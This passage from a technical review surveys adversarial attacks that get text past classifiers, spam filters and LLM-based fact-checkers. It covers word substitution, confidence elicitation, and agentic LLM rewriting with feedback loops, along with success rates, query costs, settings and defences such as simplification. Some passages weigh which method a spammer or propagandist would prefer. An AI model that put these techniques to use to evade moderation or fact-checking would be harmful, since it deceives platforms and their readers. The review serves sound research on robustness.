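Maheshwary and colleagues found that adversarial versions of long film reviews generated against one model mostly failed to fool others. BERT correctly classified 84.6% of the examples generated against a convolutional network and 80.8% of those generated against an LSTM. Its accuracy was 90.0% on the original reviews and 1.1% under direct attack. The optimisation may partly explain the poor transfer. It restores as many original words as it can while the surrogate, the model used to generate the examples, still gives the wrong label. The resulting text only just fools the surrogate, and another model's decision boundary will be somewhere else. An attacker who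 plans to transfer examples should probably stop restoring words earlier and accept a lower similarity to the original.

Transfer worked much better when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Examples made against BERT reduced the accuracy of two other models from 86.0% to 53.0% and from 84.0% to 38.5%. Unusually good transfer can be a sign that the attack changed the meaning of the text. In one of the paper's examples, the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence, which then no longer followed from the first. The correct answer had changed, so any competent model should change its answer too.

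Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, borrow only the word ranking. They train a "selector" network on labelled texts from a similar domain, such as restaurant reviews when the victim classifies film reviews. The selector learns to pick the $k$ words $X_S$ that have the highest mutual information with the label $Y$:

$$I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any words, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the selected ones. The attacker then runs the selector on the target text and starts with the words it scores highest. Ranking the words this way requires no queries to the victim, while TextFooler's ranking would take about 216 for a review of average length (215 words).

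Explain2Attack still uses the victim's probabilities to choose replacements, so the published version is not a label-only attack. A label-only attack could use its ranking, for example to decide which words to swap at the start. The ranking assumes that the same words matter in both domains. This is plausible for "superb" in reviews of films and restaurants, but less so for propaganda, where the words that signal it change with the news. Hossam and colleagues report results for whichever substitute dataset worked best against each victim. An attacker without spare queries would have to choose the dataset without seeing those results.

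### Learning from earlier attacks

Most attacks start from scratch on every text, but Zang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to learn from earlier attacks. Their method keeps a probability for choosing each word and, for each word, a probability for each substitute. It samples a set of replacements, submits the resulting texts, and makes useful choices more likely next time. When the classifier returns scores, the reward for a replacement is the drop in the score for the correct label. When it returns only a label, every replacement that fails to flip the label gets a reward of −1. This discourages failed choices, but a replacement that almost flips the label gets the same reward as one that has no effect.

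To make up for this, Zang and colleagues first train the attack against a stand-in classifier whose scores they can see. A network learns which words are usually worth changing, and the attack learns a fixed set of probabilities for choosing substitutes for each word in the vocabulary. The attack on the real classifier then starts from these probabilities.

The head start saved many queries. With counter-fitted synonyms and a limit of 1,000, the attack averaged 70 queries per film-review sentence, compared with 299 for a genetic algorithm that received only labels. On AG News, the averages were 55 and 557. However, the stand-in was BERT, and the victims were ALBERT and XLNet, language models of the same generation with similar training. Against a commercial sentiment service of unknown design, the attack averaged 34 queries and the genetic algorithm 29. With a different source of substitutes,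 the attack averaged 33 queries on that service, compared with 49 for another population-based search.

The label-only attack carries over lessons from the stand-in, but not from one of the real victim's texts to the next, even though it is described as learning from attack history. An attacker could keep a list of past successes against a filter by hand. Xu and colleagues found that the same few words flip the label on many different texts, so the attacker could try those words first. This requires enough successes to reveal a pattern, and the list becomes less useful whenever the platform retrains its filter.

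### Asking the victim how sure it is

If the victim is a language model that answers in free text, the attacker may be able to ask for the missing score. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, send two prompts for each version of a text. The first asks for several guesses at the label, usually 20, and the second asks how confident the model is in each, from "Highest" to "Lowest". The attack converts these answers to points from 5 down to 1, adds them up for each class, and computes:

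$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the total for class $c$, including a small constant. Suppose the model predicts "positive" three times with "High" confidence (4 points each) and "negative" once with "Low" confidence (2 points). Ignoring the constants, the estimated probability of "positive" is 12/14, or 0.86.

The attack randomly selects up to five words, tries synonyms for each, and keeps any replacement that lowers the estimate for the current label. It starts from the original text, so it never has to repair a badly damaged one. In one example, the language model Llama 3 had classified a description of a film, "a refreshingly serious look at young women", as positive. Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised the estimate for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33 but didn't flip the label, so a label-only attacker would have seen no effect. Changing "look" to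 "heed" then raised the estimate to 0.78 and flipped the label, although the resulting phrase, "a blithely serious heed at young women", is unnatural English.

Formento and colleagues compared this attack with SSPAttack and TextHoaxer. They counted a flip as a success only if the altered text had a similarity of at least 0.84. These are the results against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where the last column divides the average queries for all attempts by the success rate:

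| Texts | Attack | Success rate | Queries per successful attempt | Queries per success, including failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Confidence elicitation | 19.7% | 26 | 111 |
| Film reviews | SSPAttack | 9.7% | 83 | 114 |
| Film reviews | TextHoaxer | 8.4% | 171 | 296 |
| AG News | Confidence elicitation | 30.7% | 42 | 139 |
| AG News | SSPAttack | 26.7% | 153 | 163 |
| AG News | TextHoaxer | 19.4% | 100 | 125 |

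Confidence elicitation succeeded most often, but its large saving in queries nearly disappears when failed attacks are included in the count. SSPAttack stops after a few queries if its random start doesn't flip the label, while confidence elicitation continues. An attacker with one important message should prefer confidence elicitation for its higher success rate. A spammer who can choose among many messages would do about as well with SSPAttack on film reviews and slightly better with TextHoaxer on news.

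Each of these queries also takes more computation, because the model has to write out 20 guesses and 20 confidence levels. Attacking 500 film reviews took 17.5 hours with confidence elicitation, 6.5 hours with TextHoaxer and 23 hours with SSPAttack. The query saving is even smaller if the count treats the two prompts for each version as one query.

The results don't clearly show that the method fails when a model judges its own confidence badly. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, Llama's stated confidence scored only 0.66 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.97 on film reviews. Yet the attack had its highest success rate on StrategyQA, at 45.7%. Llama answered only 60.2% of the original questions correctly, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses that were easy to overturn. Formento and colleagues also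 tested GPT-4o, which was more robust to word substitutions even though it was better at stating its confidence.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker in these experiments writes the whole prompt, including the instruction to classify the text. A platform that moderates posts with a language model writes its own prompt and shows users only the decision, so they can't ask the model how confident it is. The method suits services that report the model's confidence or let users question the model directly. Formento and colleagues suggest that even these services could defend themselves by watching for repeated requests for confidence or for a series of nearly identical texts.

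### Settings that an outsider cannot tune

Every method leaves its user several choices. Nearly all require a source of synonyms, a way of measuring similarity and a query budget. The other main settings, with published values, are:

| Attack | Settings and published values |
|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Words replaced at the start (up to 30%), population (30), mutations per word (25), generations (100) |
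| TextHoaxer | Weights for similarity and the two penalties (1, 0.1, 0.1), size of nudge (0.5), step sizes (0.3 and 0.05), starting magnitude (0.3) |
| SSPAttack | Synonyms sampled (5), when to return to an earlier version (after 3 attempts without improvement) |
| HQA-Attack | Synonyms sampled (5), neighbours sampled (5), the same rule for returning |
| Explain2Attack | Substitute dataset, number of selected words, minimum similarity |
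| Zang and colleagues' attack | Stand-in victim (BERT), learning rates (0.2 and 0.5), discount for later rewards (0.4), maximum share of words changed (25%) |
| Confidence elicitation | Words attacked (5), guesses requested (20, or 6 for StrategyQA), minimum similarity (0.84), wording of the prompts |

An attacker doesn't need labelled data to use the first four, because someone who writes a spam message already knows its correct label. Explain2Attack and the attack by Zang and colleagues need labelled texts to train the selector or the stand-in. For the rest, queries are the scarce resource. Maheshwary and colleagues tuned the genetic attack on data held out from each dataset, which is easy with a local copy of the victim. Testing three values of one setting on 20 texts, with 1,000 queries each, takes 60,000 queries. At the price and speed of Zang and colleagues' queries, that would cost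 $120 and take about 17 hours. At 50 posts a day, it would take more than three years.

Some evidence suggests that default settings carry over. Liu and colleagues used the same sample sizes for HQA-Attack on all eight datasets, and it had the highest similarity on every one. It also beat TextHoaxer on both cloud services. However, the cloud tests don't show how often the attack succeeded, and the victim models all classified short reviews, much like those in one of the datasets the team had used to develop the attack.

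Against BERT, SSPAttack scored higher on similarity and changed fewer words than TextHoaxer on every dataset. Against the language model Mistral 7B, TextHoaxer succeeded more often than SSPAttack on film reviews (16.1% to 14.1%) and AG News (26.4% to 20.0%), so a user who relied on the BERT results would have chosen the less successful attack. Both attacks' success rates were also far below the 97% or more that random replacements achieved against BERT on similar texts. The similarity requirement probably explains much of that drop, but the victim models and search limits also differed.

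How well some default settings work depends predictably on the length of the text. Five randomly chosen words make up a quarter of a 20-word review but less than 1% of a 700-word article, where they would probably miss every important word. Formento and colleagues found that attacking more words and trying more synonyms raised success, especially on the longer AG News texts. An attacker can adjust these settings for length without any queries, and can check on a surrogate whether a synonym source or minimum similarity gives readable text.

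How much an attack must change a text to find a starting point depends on the victim model. On AG News, random replacements cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.8%, but versions with three different defences kept 12.6% to 21.7%. A spam filter might be harder still to fool if it treats awkward wording as a sign of spam, because random synonyms would then push a message further from the decision boundary. When an attack never finds a starting point, its user can't tell whether to replace more words, try other synonyms or give up on that message, because every failed attempt returns the same label.

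## Rewriting with a language model and little or no feedback

An attacker can ask a language model for a fluent rewrite of a text and submit the result, instead of searching for damaging words. In the simplest case, the attacker makes one attempt without having seen any of the victim model's earlier answers. Recent tests of such attacks have mostly targeted fact-checking systems, which gather evidence about a claim and then judge whether it is true. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that rewording the claim is much more practical than tampering with the evidence, because many of these systems now search the open web.

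### One attempt, no feedback

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested six simple attacks that make one altered version of each claim without querying the victim system. Three change individual words by replacing about 10% of them with random synonyms from WordNet, adding typing errors to about 10%, or swapping the positions of words. The other three rewrite the claim by translating it into German and back, or by prompting the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 for a neutral paraphrase or an informal version.

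The claims came from two collections that people had checked against Wikipedia: FEVER, whose claims average about 8 words, and FEVEROUS, whose claims average about 25. The three victims, built on RoBERTa, Llama 3 and Mistral, received each claim with the correct evidence. Before any attack, their average accuracy was 92.0% on FEVER and 87.7% on FEVEROUS. It fell by the following number of percentage points:

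| Attack | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Typing errors | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Paraphrase | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Informal style | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Words trading places | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Back-translation | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Persuasion (random technique) | 15.8 | 12.5 |

With a single blind attempt, random synonyms did more damage than any of the three plain rewrites, the reverse of the order in TREPAT's tests with 50 queries. But some of these changes may not count as successful attacks, because one badly chosen synonym can change what an eight-word claim asserts. Leite and colleagues had people check only the persuasive rewrites.

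An older experiment suggests that carefully chosen synonyms are much weaker than paraphrases. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested PromptAttack on GPT-3.5. In this attack, the victim model itself writes the altered text, given the original text, the correct label and one of nine editing instructions. A filter then discards results with a low BERTScore, as well as character and word edits that change more than 15% of the words. Averaged over six test sets, replacing up to two words with synonyms succeeded on 3.2% of texts, paraphrasing on 9.6% and changing the sentence structure on 11.8%. Paraphrases had an advantage because the limit on changed words did not apply to them.

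Changing up to two letters beat all three, at 14.6%. But one of the printed successes changed "really bad movies" to "really sad movies", so even a tiny edit that passes the filter can change the opinion a text expresses.

The persuasion attack in the table asks Qwen2.5 to reword a claim with one of 15 rhetorical techniques, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism or deliberate vagueness. It worked mostly on true claims, so it would do little to help a propagandist spread a false one. When the technique was chosen at random, the RoBERTa victim rejected 39% of the true FEVER claims it had previously accepted, but accepted only 7.0% of the false ones it had previously rejected. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 45% and 3.9%.

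Deliberate vagueness worked much better, getting 38% of false claims past the victim on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. The rewrites changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months" and "Thanksgiving" to "holiday season". In separate tests of two search methods, they also made the evidence much harder to find.

Whether such a rewrite preserves the claim depends on how strict the test is. Leite and colleagues had an annotator judge rewrites against the evidence without seeing the original claims. For the 15 techniques they kept, the verdict matched the original label 90.2% of the time. The remaining 9.8% exceeds the share of false claims that a randomly chosen technique got accepted, so invalid rewrites could account for all of those successes. Invalid rewrites can't account for the success of vagueness, because 28 of the 30 vague rewrites checked kept the correct label. But a vague rewrite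 can keep the label and still assert less, as when a false claim about Thanksgiving becomes a false claim about the holiday season.

### A stricter test of single rewrites

A stricter test requires the rewrite to assert everything in the original claim. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways. The models saw the evidence but received no feedback from the victim. An automatic check split each original claim $C$ into a set of elementary facts $A(C)$ and looked for every fact $a$ in the rewrite $C'$:

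$$\mathcal{H}(C, C') = \prod_{a \in A(C)} \mathrm{Pres}(a, C')$$

$\mathrm{Pres}$ is 1 if the rewrite still implies the fact and 0 if it does not, so losing a single fact makes $\mathcal{H}$ zero. The rewrite may add material. With $N$ claims that the victim $FV$ originally judged correctly, using evidence $E_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, the valid success rate is:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[FV(C'_i, E_i) \neq y_i\right]\,\mathcal{H}(C_i, C'_i)$$

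In one example, the claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, but the evidence gave the year as 2007. Mistral changed the year to 2007 and added that some insiders claimed filming took place in 2005. The victim changed its answer, so an ordinary success rate would count the attack as a success, even though the rewrite no longer contained the false claim about 2010.

The results for three of the five methods show how much the choice of rewriter matters:

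| Method | Rewriter | Gemma victim: flipped | Flipped, claim intact | BERT victim: flipped | Flipped, claim intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% | 2.4% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| Everyday wording | Mistral | 40.5% | 4.8% | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Added complexity | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| Added complexity | Mistral | 68.3% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| Removing details | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
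| Removing details | Mistral | 78.4% | 0.3% | 49.9% | 0.0% |

Mistral flipped far more labels, but mostly by changing the claim. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites are the best evidence that one blind attempt can work, since 51.7% of them fooled the BERT victim while keeping the claim intact. Against the newer Gemma victim, the figure was only 7.5%.

Ordinary similarity filters would have missed most of the invalid rewrites. When GPT-4.1 removed details, requiring a sentence-vector similarity of at least 0.65 lowered its success rate against Gemma only from 41.1% to 40.3%, although just 2.1% of attempts were valid successes. The automatic validity check agreed with human annotators on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. Most of its mistakes were accepting invalid rewrites, so the reported rates of valid success may still be slightly too high.

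In a small follow-up, Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 restore the missing content in 40 invalid successes. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still caused the victim model to err. Most of these attacks had evidently worked because the claim had changed.

### Two models and ten attempts

An attacker who can make a few attempts and see the answers can adjust the rewrites. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, limit the attacker to ten queries per claim, each answered only with "true" or "false". TREPAT could not run under these conditions because it needs scores. Their attack repeats four steps:

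1. *Rewrite the claim.* GPT-4o rewords it, following general instructions about style and meaning.
2. *Check the result.* Four automatic checks test whether the meaning survived and whether the text reads well.
3. *Query the victim.* The attack ends if the rewrite passes every check and the victim gives the wrong answer.
4. *Revise the instructions.* A second copy of GPT-4o reads the failed attempts and their results, then writes new instructions for the first.

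The first check requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.61 between sentence vectors, and the second requires a rescaled BERTScore of at least 0.77. GPT-4o then checks whether the core assertion is unchanged, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini checks grammar and readability. The published procedure queries the victim even when a rewrite has failed a check, so an attacker could save queries by running the checks first.

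The main victims were three systems that search the web before giving a verdict. Verifact and ICL are research systems that use GPT-4o-mini and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model respectively, and the third is a commercial service from Perplexity. On 500 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, Bethany and colleagues compared three versions of their attack with four older ones:

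| Attack | Verifact | ICL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, revised using all attempts | 40.34% | 30.35% | 19.95% |
| Rewriting, revised using the last attempt | 39.56% | 25.00% | 18.14% |
| Rewriting, fixed instructions | 35.92% | 20.11% | 14.55% |
| CLARE (words) | 1.46% | 3.90% | 0.46% |
| TextFooler (words) | 2.18% | 3.09% | 1.16% |
| TextBugger (words and characters) | 1.94% | 2.80% | 0.00% |
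| DeepWordBug (characters) | 1.46% | 1.97% | 0.23% |

They also attacked ClaimBuster, an older keyword-matching system, and succeeded on 97.02% of claims. But they counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, and ClaimBuster often gave that answer when a claim's wording no longer matched its records. An attacker could count this as a success only if the platform published claims it couldn't check.

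Revising the instructions raised the success rate by 4 to 10 percentage points on the three modern systems, but most of the success came without any revision. The largest gain was on ICL, although Perplexity was the hardest to fool. This does not fit Bethany and colleagues' claim that revision helps most against the most robust targets.

The stated margins of error, such as ±4.3 points for Verifact, are slightly too small. They are based on 500 attacked claims, but the success rates count only claims that were originally judged correctly. The table's lowest rate above zero is 0.23%, which is one success in the 431 claims Perplexity originally judged correctly, whereas one in 500 would be 0.20%. With the smaller denominator, the margin for Verifact is about ±4.7 points.

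### How much of the lead comes from access?

The two kinds of attack did not have the same access, so the gap between 40% and 4% is less decisive than it looks. The rewriting attack queried the real victim up to ten times. The word- and character-level attacks need scores, so they attacked a surrogate, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar political statements.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. They argue that the version with fixed instructions separates the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of direct access, because it still beats the older attacks by a wide margin. But that version also had direct access and up to ten attempts, so its results show only that revising the instructions explains little of the lead. We can't tell how much of the lead comes from direct access, because no word-level attack had the same access.

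The older attacks may have faced a second handicap. All methods were allowed ten queries. If this limit applied to the surrogate, TextFooler would have run out while still ranking the words of an average statement, which is 103 characters long. Limiting queries to the surrogate would make little sense, since attackers can query their own model as often as they like. The label-only word attacks that start from random synonyms could have queried the victims directly, although ten queries would have left them little room to repair the text.

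The number of attempts matters a great deal when the victim's answers are unstable. Verifact, ICL and Perplexity all rely on live searches and language models, which may not give the same answer every time. Suppose a victim gives a wrong answer to a claim it usually gets right with probability $q$, whatever the wording. The chance of at least one wrong answer in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

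With $q = 0.02$, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time and ten attempts succeed 18% of the time. This alone would produce a gap about as large as the one between the older attacks and fixed-instruction rewriting on ICL or Perplexity. Submitting each original claim ten times would show how much of the success comes from instability, but the comparison doesn't include this control.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often a single rewrite succeeds. If every attempt on every claim had the same chance of success, the success rates with fixed instructions would imply 1.6% per attempt on Perplexity, 2.2% on ICL and 4.4% on Verifact. The first attempt probably succeeds more often than that, because some claims are easier to attack and need few attempts. With revised instructions, the attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts. A single rewrite may therefore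 beat the older attacks, but by a much smaller margin than the one in the table.

### Claims that become more cautious

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They also used more hedging words, such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues describe these as changes of style that make it harder to match evidence to the claim.

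Hedges can also change the claim. Suppose the original is "The governor closed three hospitals", which is false, and the rewrite is "The governor reportedly closed some hospitals." The rewrite omits the number, and it could be true merely because someone had reported closures. If the victim labels the rewrite true, that label may be correct. The rewrite would fail the one-way test used by Cen and colleagues because it doesn't imply the original claim.

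The attack's checks may not catch such changes. Its minimum vector similarity of 0.61 is lower than the 0.65 that let through nearly all of GPT-4.1's detail-removing rewrites, although the two studies may have used different vector models. Successful rewrites had average BERTScores of 0.84 to 0.86, but a rewrite can score high even when one crucial word has changed. The remaining check has GPT-4o judge whether its own rewrites keep the core assertion.

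Three annotators helped set the thresholds by judging 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, with an agreement of 0.61 on meaning (1 is perfect). But nobody rated the rewrites that fooled the victims, which are the ones most likely to have changed the claim. The rates of 20% to 40% are therefore upper estimates of how often the attack succeeded with the claim intact, and the true figures could be much lower.

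A hedged claim is good enough for some attackers. A rumour that a governor "reportedly" closed hospitals may mislead readers almost as well as a flat assertion. But hedging may change the correct verdict, so someone measuring a fact-checker's accuracy can't assume the original verdict still applies.

### Money, time and settings

Bethany and colleagues estimate that attacking one claim takes 45 to 90 seconds and costs $0.30 to $0.50 at GPT-4o's prices. If every attack costs about the same, one success costs roughly $0.75 to $1.25 on Verifact and $1.50 to $2.50 on Perplexity. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues cost far more, about $11 per successful film review, although the tasks differ.

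Running costs are therefore small for someone with one important message, but a spammer with 100,000 messages would face a bill of $30,000 to $50,000, which could be prohibitive. Stopping after five attempts would save about half the cost and still flip most of the claims that the full attack can.

The attack needs no training and no tuning on the victim, partly because its designers had already tuned it. They chose the similarity thresholds and GPT-4o's sampling temperature, which controls how random its wording is. The temperature starts at 1.0, rises by 0.1 per attempt after the fifth, and stops at 1.5. They picked this schedule using 50 held-out claims, and alternatives did only slightly worse, so a user could probably keep the schedule.

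Bethany and colleagues withheld their instructions to the models to discourage misuse, so anyone who wants to repeat the attack has to write and test their own. This takes less skill than designing a search over words, but an ordinary user can't copy the instructions that the reported success rates depend on.

### Simplifying the text before classifying it

Longer sentences and added qualifications suggested a defence. Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o put each altered claim into simple, direct language before the victim judged it:

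| Victim | Success without defence | Success with defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |

Their simplifier also removes ambiguous qualifiers. This may work partly by turning a weakened claim back into the original one, which would support the suspicion that hedging had changed the meaning. It could also harm honest writers, because dropping "might" from "The drug might cause headaches" makes a stronger claim that the evidence may not support. The published results cover only altered claims, so they don't show how often the defence turns correct verdicts on unaltered claims into wrong ones.

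The test also appears to have used finished rewrites from attacks on undefended victims. An attacker who queried a defended system would see which rewrites survived simplification and could adapt. The reductions of 48% to 65% are therefore best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The defender also has to run an extra model call on every text, including the great majority that are unaltered.

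### Asking a model to explain the label

A victim's labels alone don't show why an attempt failed, but another language model can generate a possible reason. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks based on this idea. In DyDec, one model generates a likely explanation for the victim's label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. StaDec is a simpler version in which one model does all three jobs, guided by fixed feedback messages. In both, another model rates the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and the attack gets up to eight rounds of feedback.

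PromptAttack needs only labels too, but uses them differently. In its strongest form, the model writes nine versions of the text and the attacker submits them to find one that fools the victim. Failed versions don't influence later ones. Sultana and colleagues compared all three attacks on GPT-4o:

| Texts | DyDec | StaDec | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
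| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% |
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0.0% |

PromptAttack averaged a 48.3% success rate on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and Sultana and colleagues removed its fidelity filters, which should have raised the success rate. Newer models are probably harder to fool with small, unguided edits. But the tests also used different tasks, and the 2025 test deliberately chose clear cases, such as severely toxic comments and statements that PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire". Some of the decline may therefore come from texts that were harder to attack.

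The high rates for hate speech and toxic comments are the least convincing. In one example, DyDec replaced an insulting word for a woman with "this person". In another, it removed the swearing from an angry comment. These edits made the texts less hateful or toxic, so it was reasonable for the victim model's label to change. In a political example, the rewrite said that a congressman "supported" a loan guarantee, where the original said he "is responsible for" it, which is a stronger accusation.

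Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks had such neutralising effects. They also found that some spam rewrites replaced links and telephone numbers with placeholders. A real spammer would have to restore the links and numbers, and the message might then no longer get past the filter. On Llama-3-70B, StaDec beat DyDec on both spam collections, but many of StaDec's texts were short fragments of the originals that the similarity model had wrongly rated as close matches.

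Depending on the task and the model that wrote the texts, 68% to 100% of DyDec's successful texts also fooled a different classifier. Any competent classifier should change its answer when a rewrite removes an insult, so this isn't necessarily the strength that Sultana and colleagues take it to be. Paraphrasing the altered texts before classification undid only 1% to 25% of DyDec's successes, perhaps partly because a paraphrase of a polite comment is still polite.

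DyDec still works when the attacker doesn't know which model the victim uses. With GPT-4o writing the attacks and Llama-3-70B as the victim, it succeeded on 53.1% of spam text messages and 47.8% of the second spam collection. These figures are probably the most useful for judging a spammer's chances, although the missing links are a caveat.

DyDec cost $0.070 per text on GPT-4o and StaDec $0.015. If these averages apply to spam text messages, each success cost about $0.14 with DyDec and $0.06 with StaDec. A spammer who can choose among many messages would pay less per success with StaDec, while someone who needs a particular message to get through would prefer DyDec's higher success rate.

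Three of these studies appeared in 2026, but Leite, Cen, Bethany, Sultana and their colleagues all used language models released before then. Sultana and colleagues expect their attacks to grow stronger as the models that write them improve. The models that classify texts are improving too, and PromptAttack's results on GPT-4o suggest that an attack can lose most of its effectiveness within two years.
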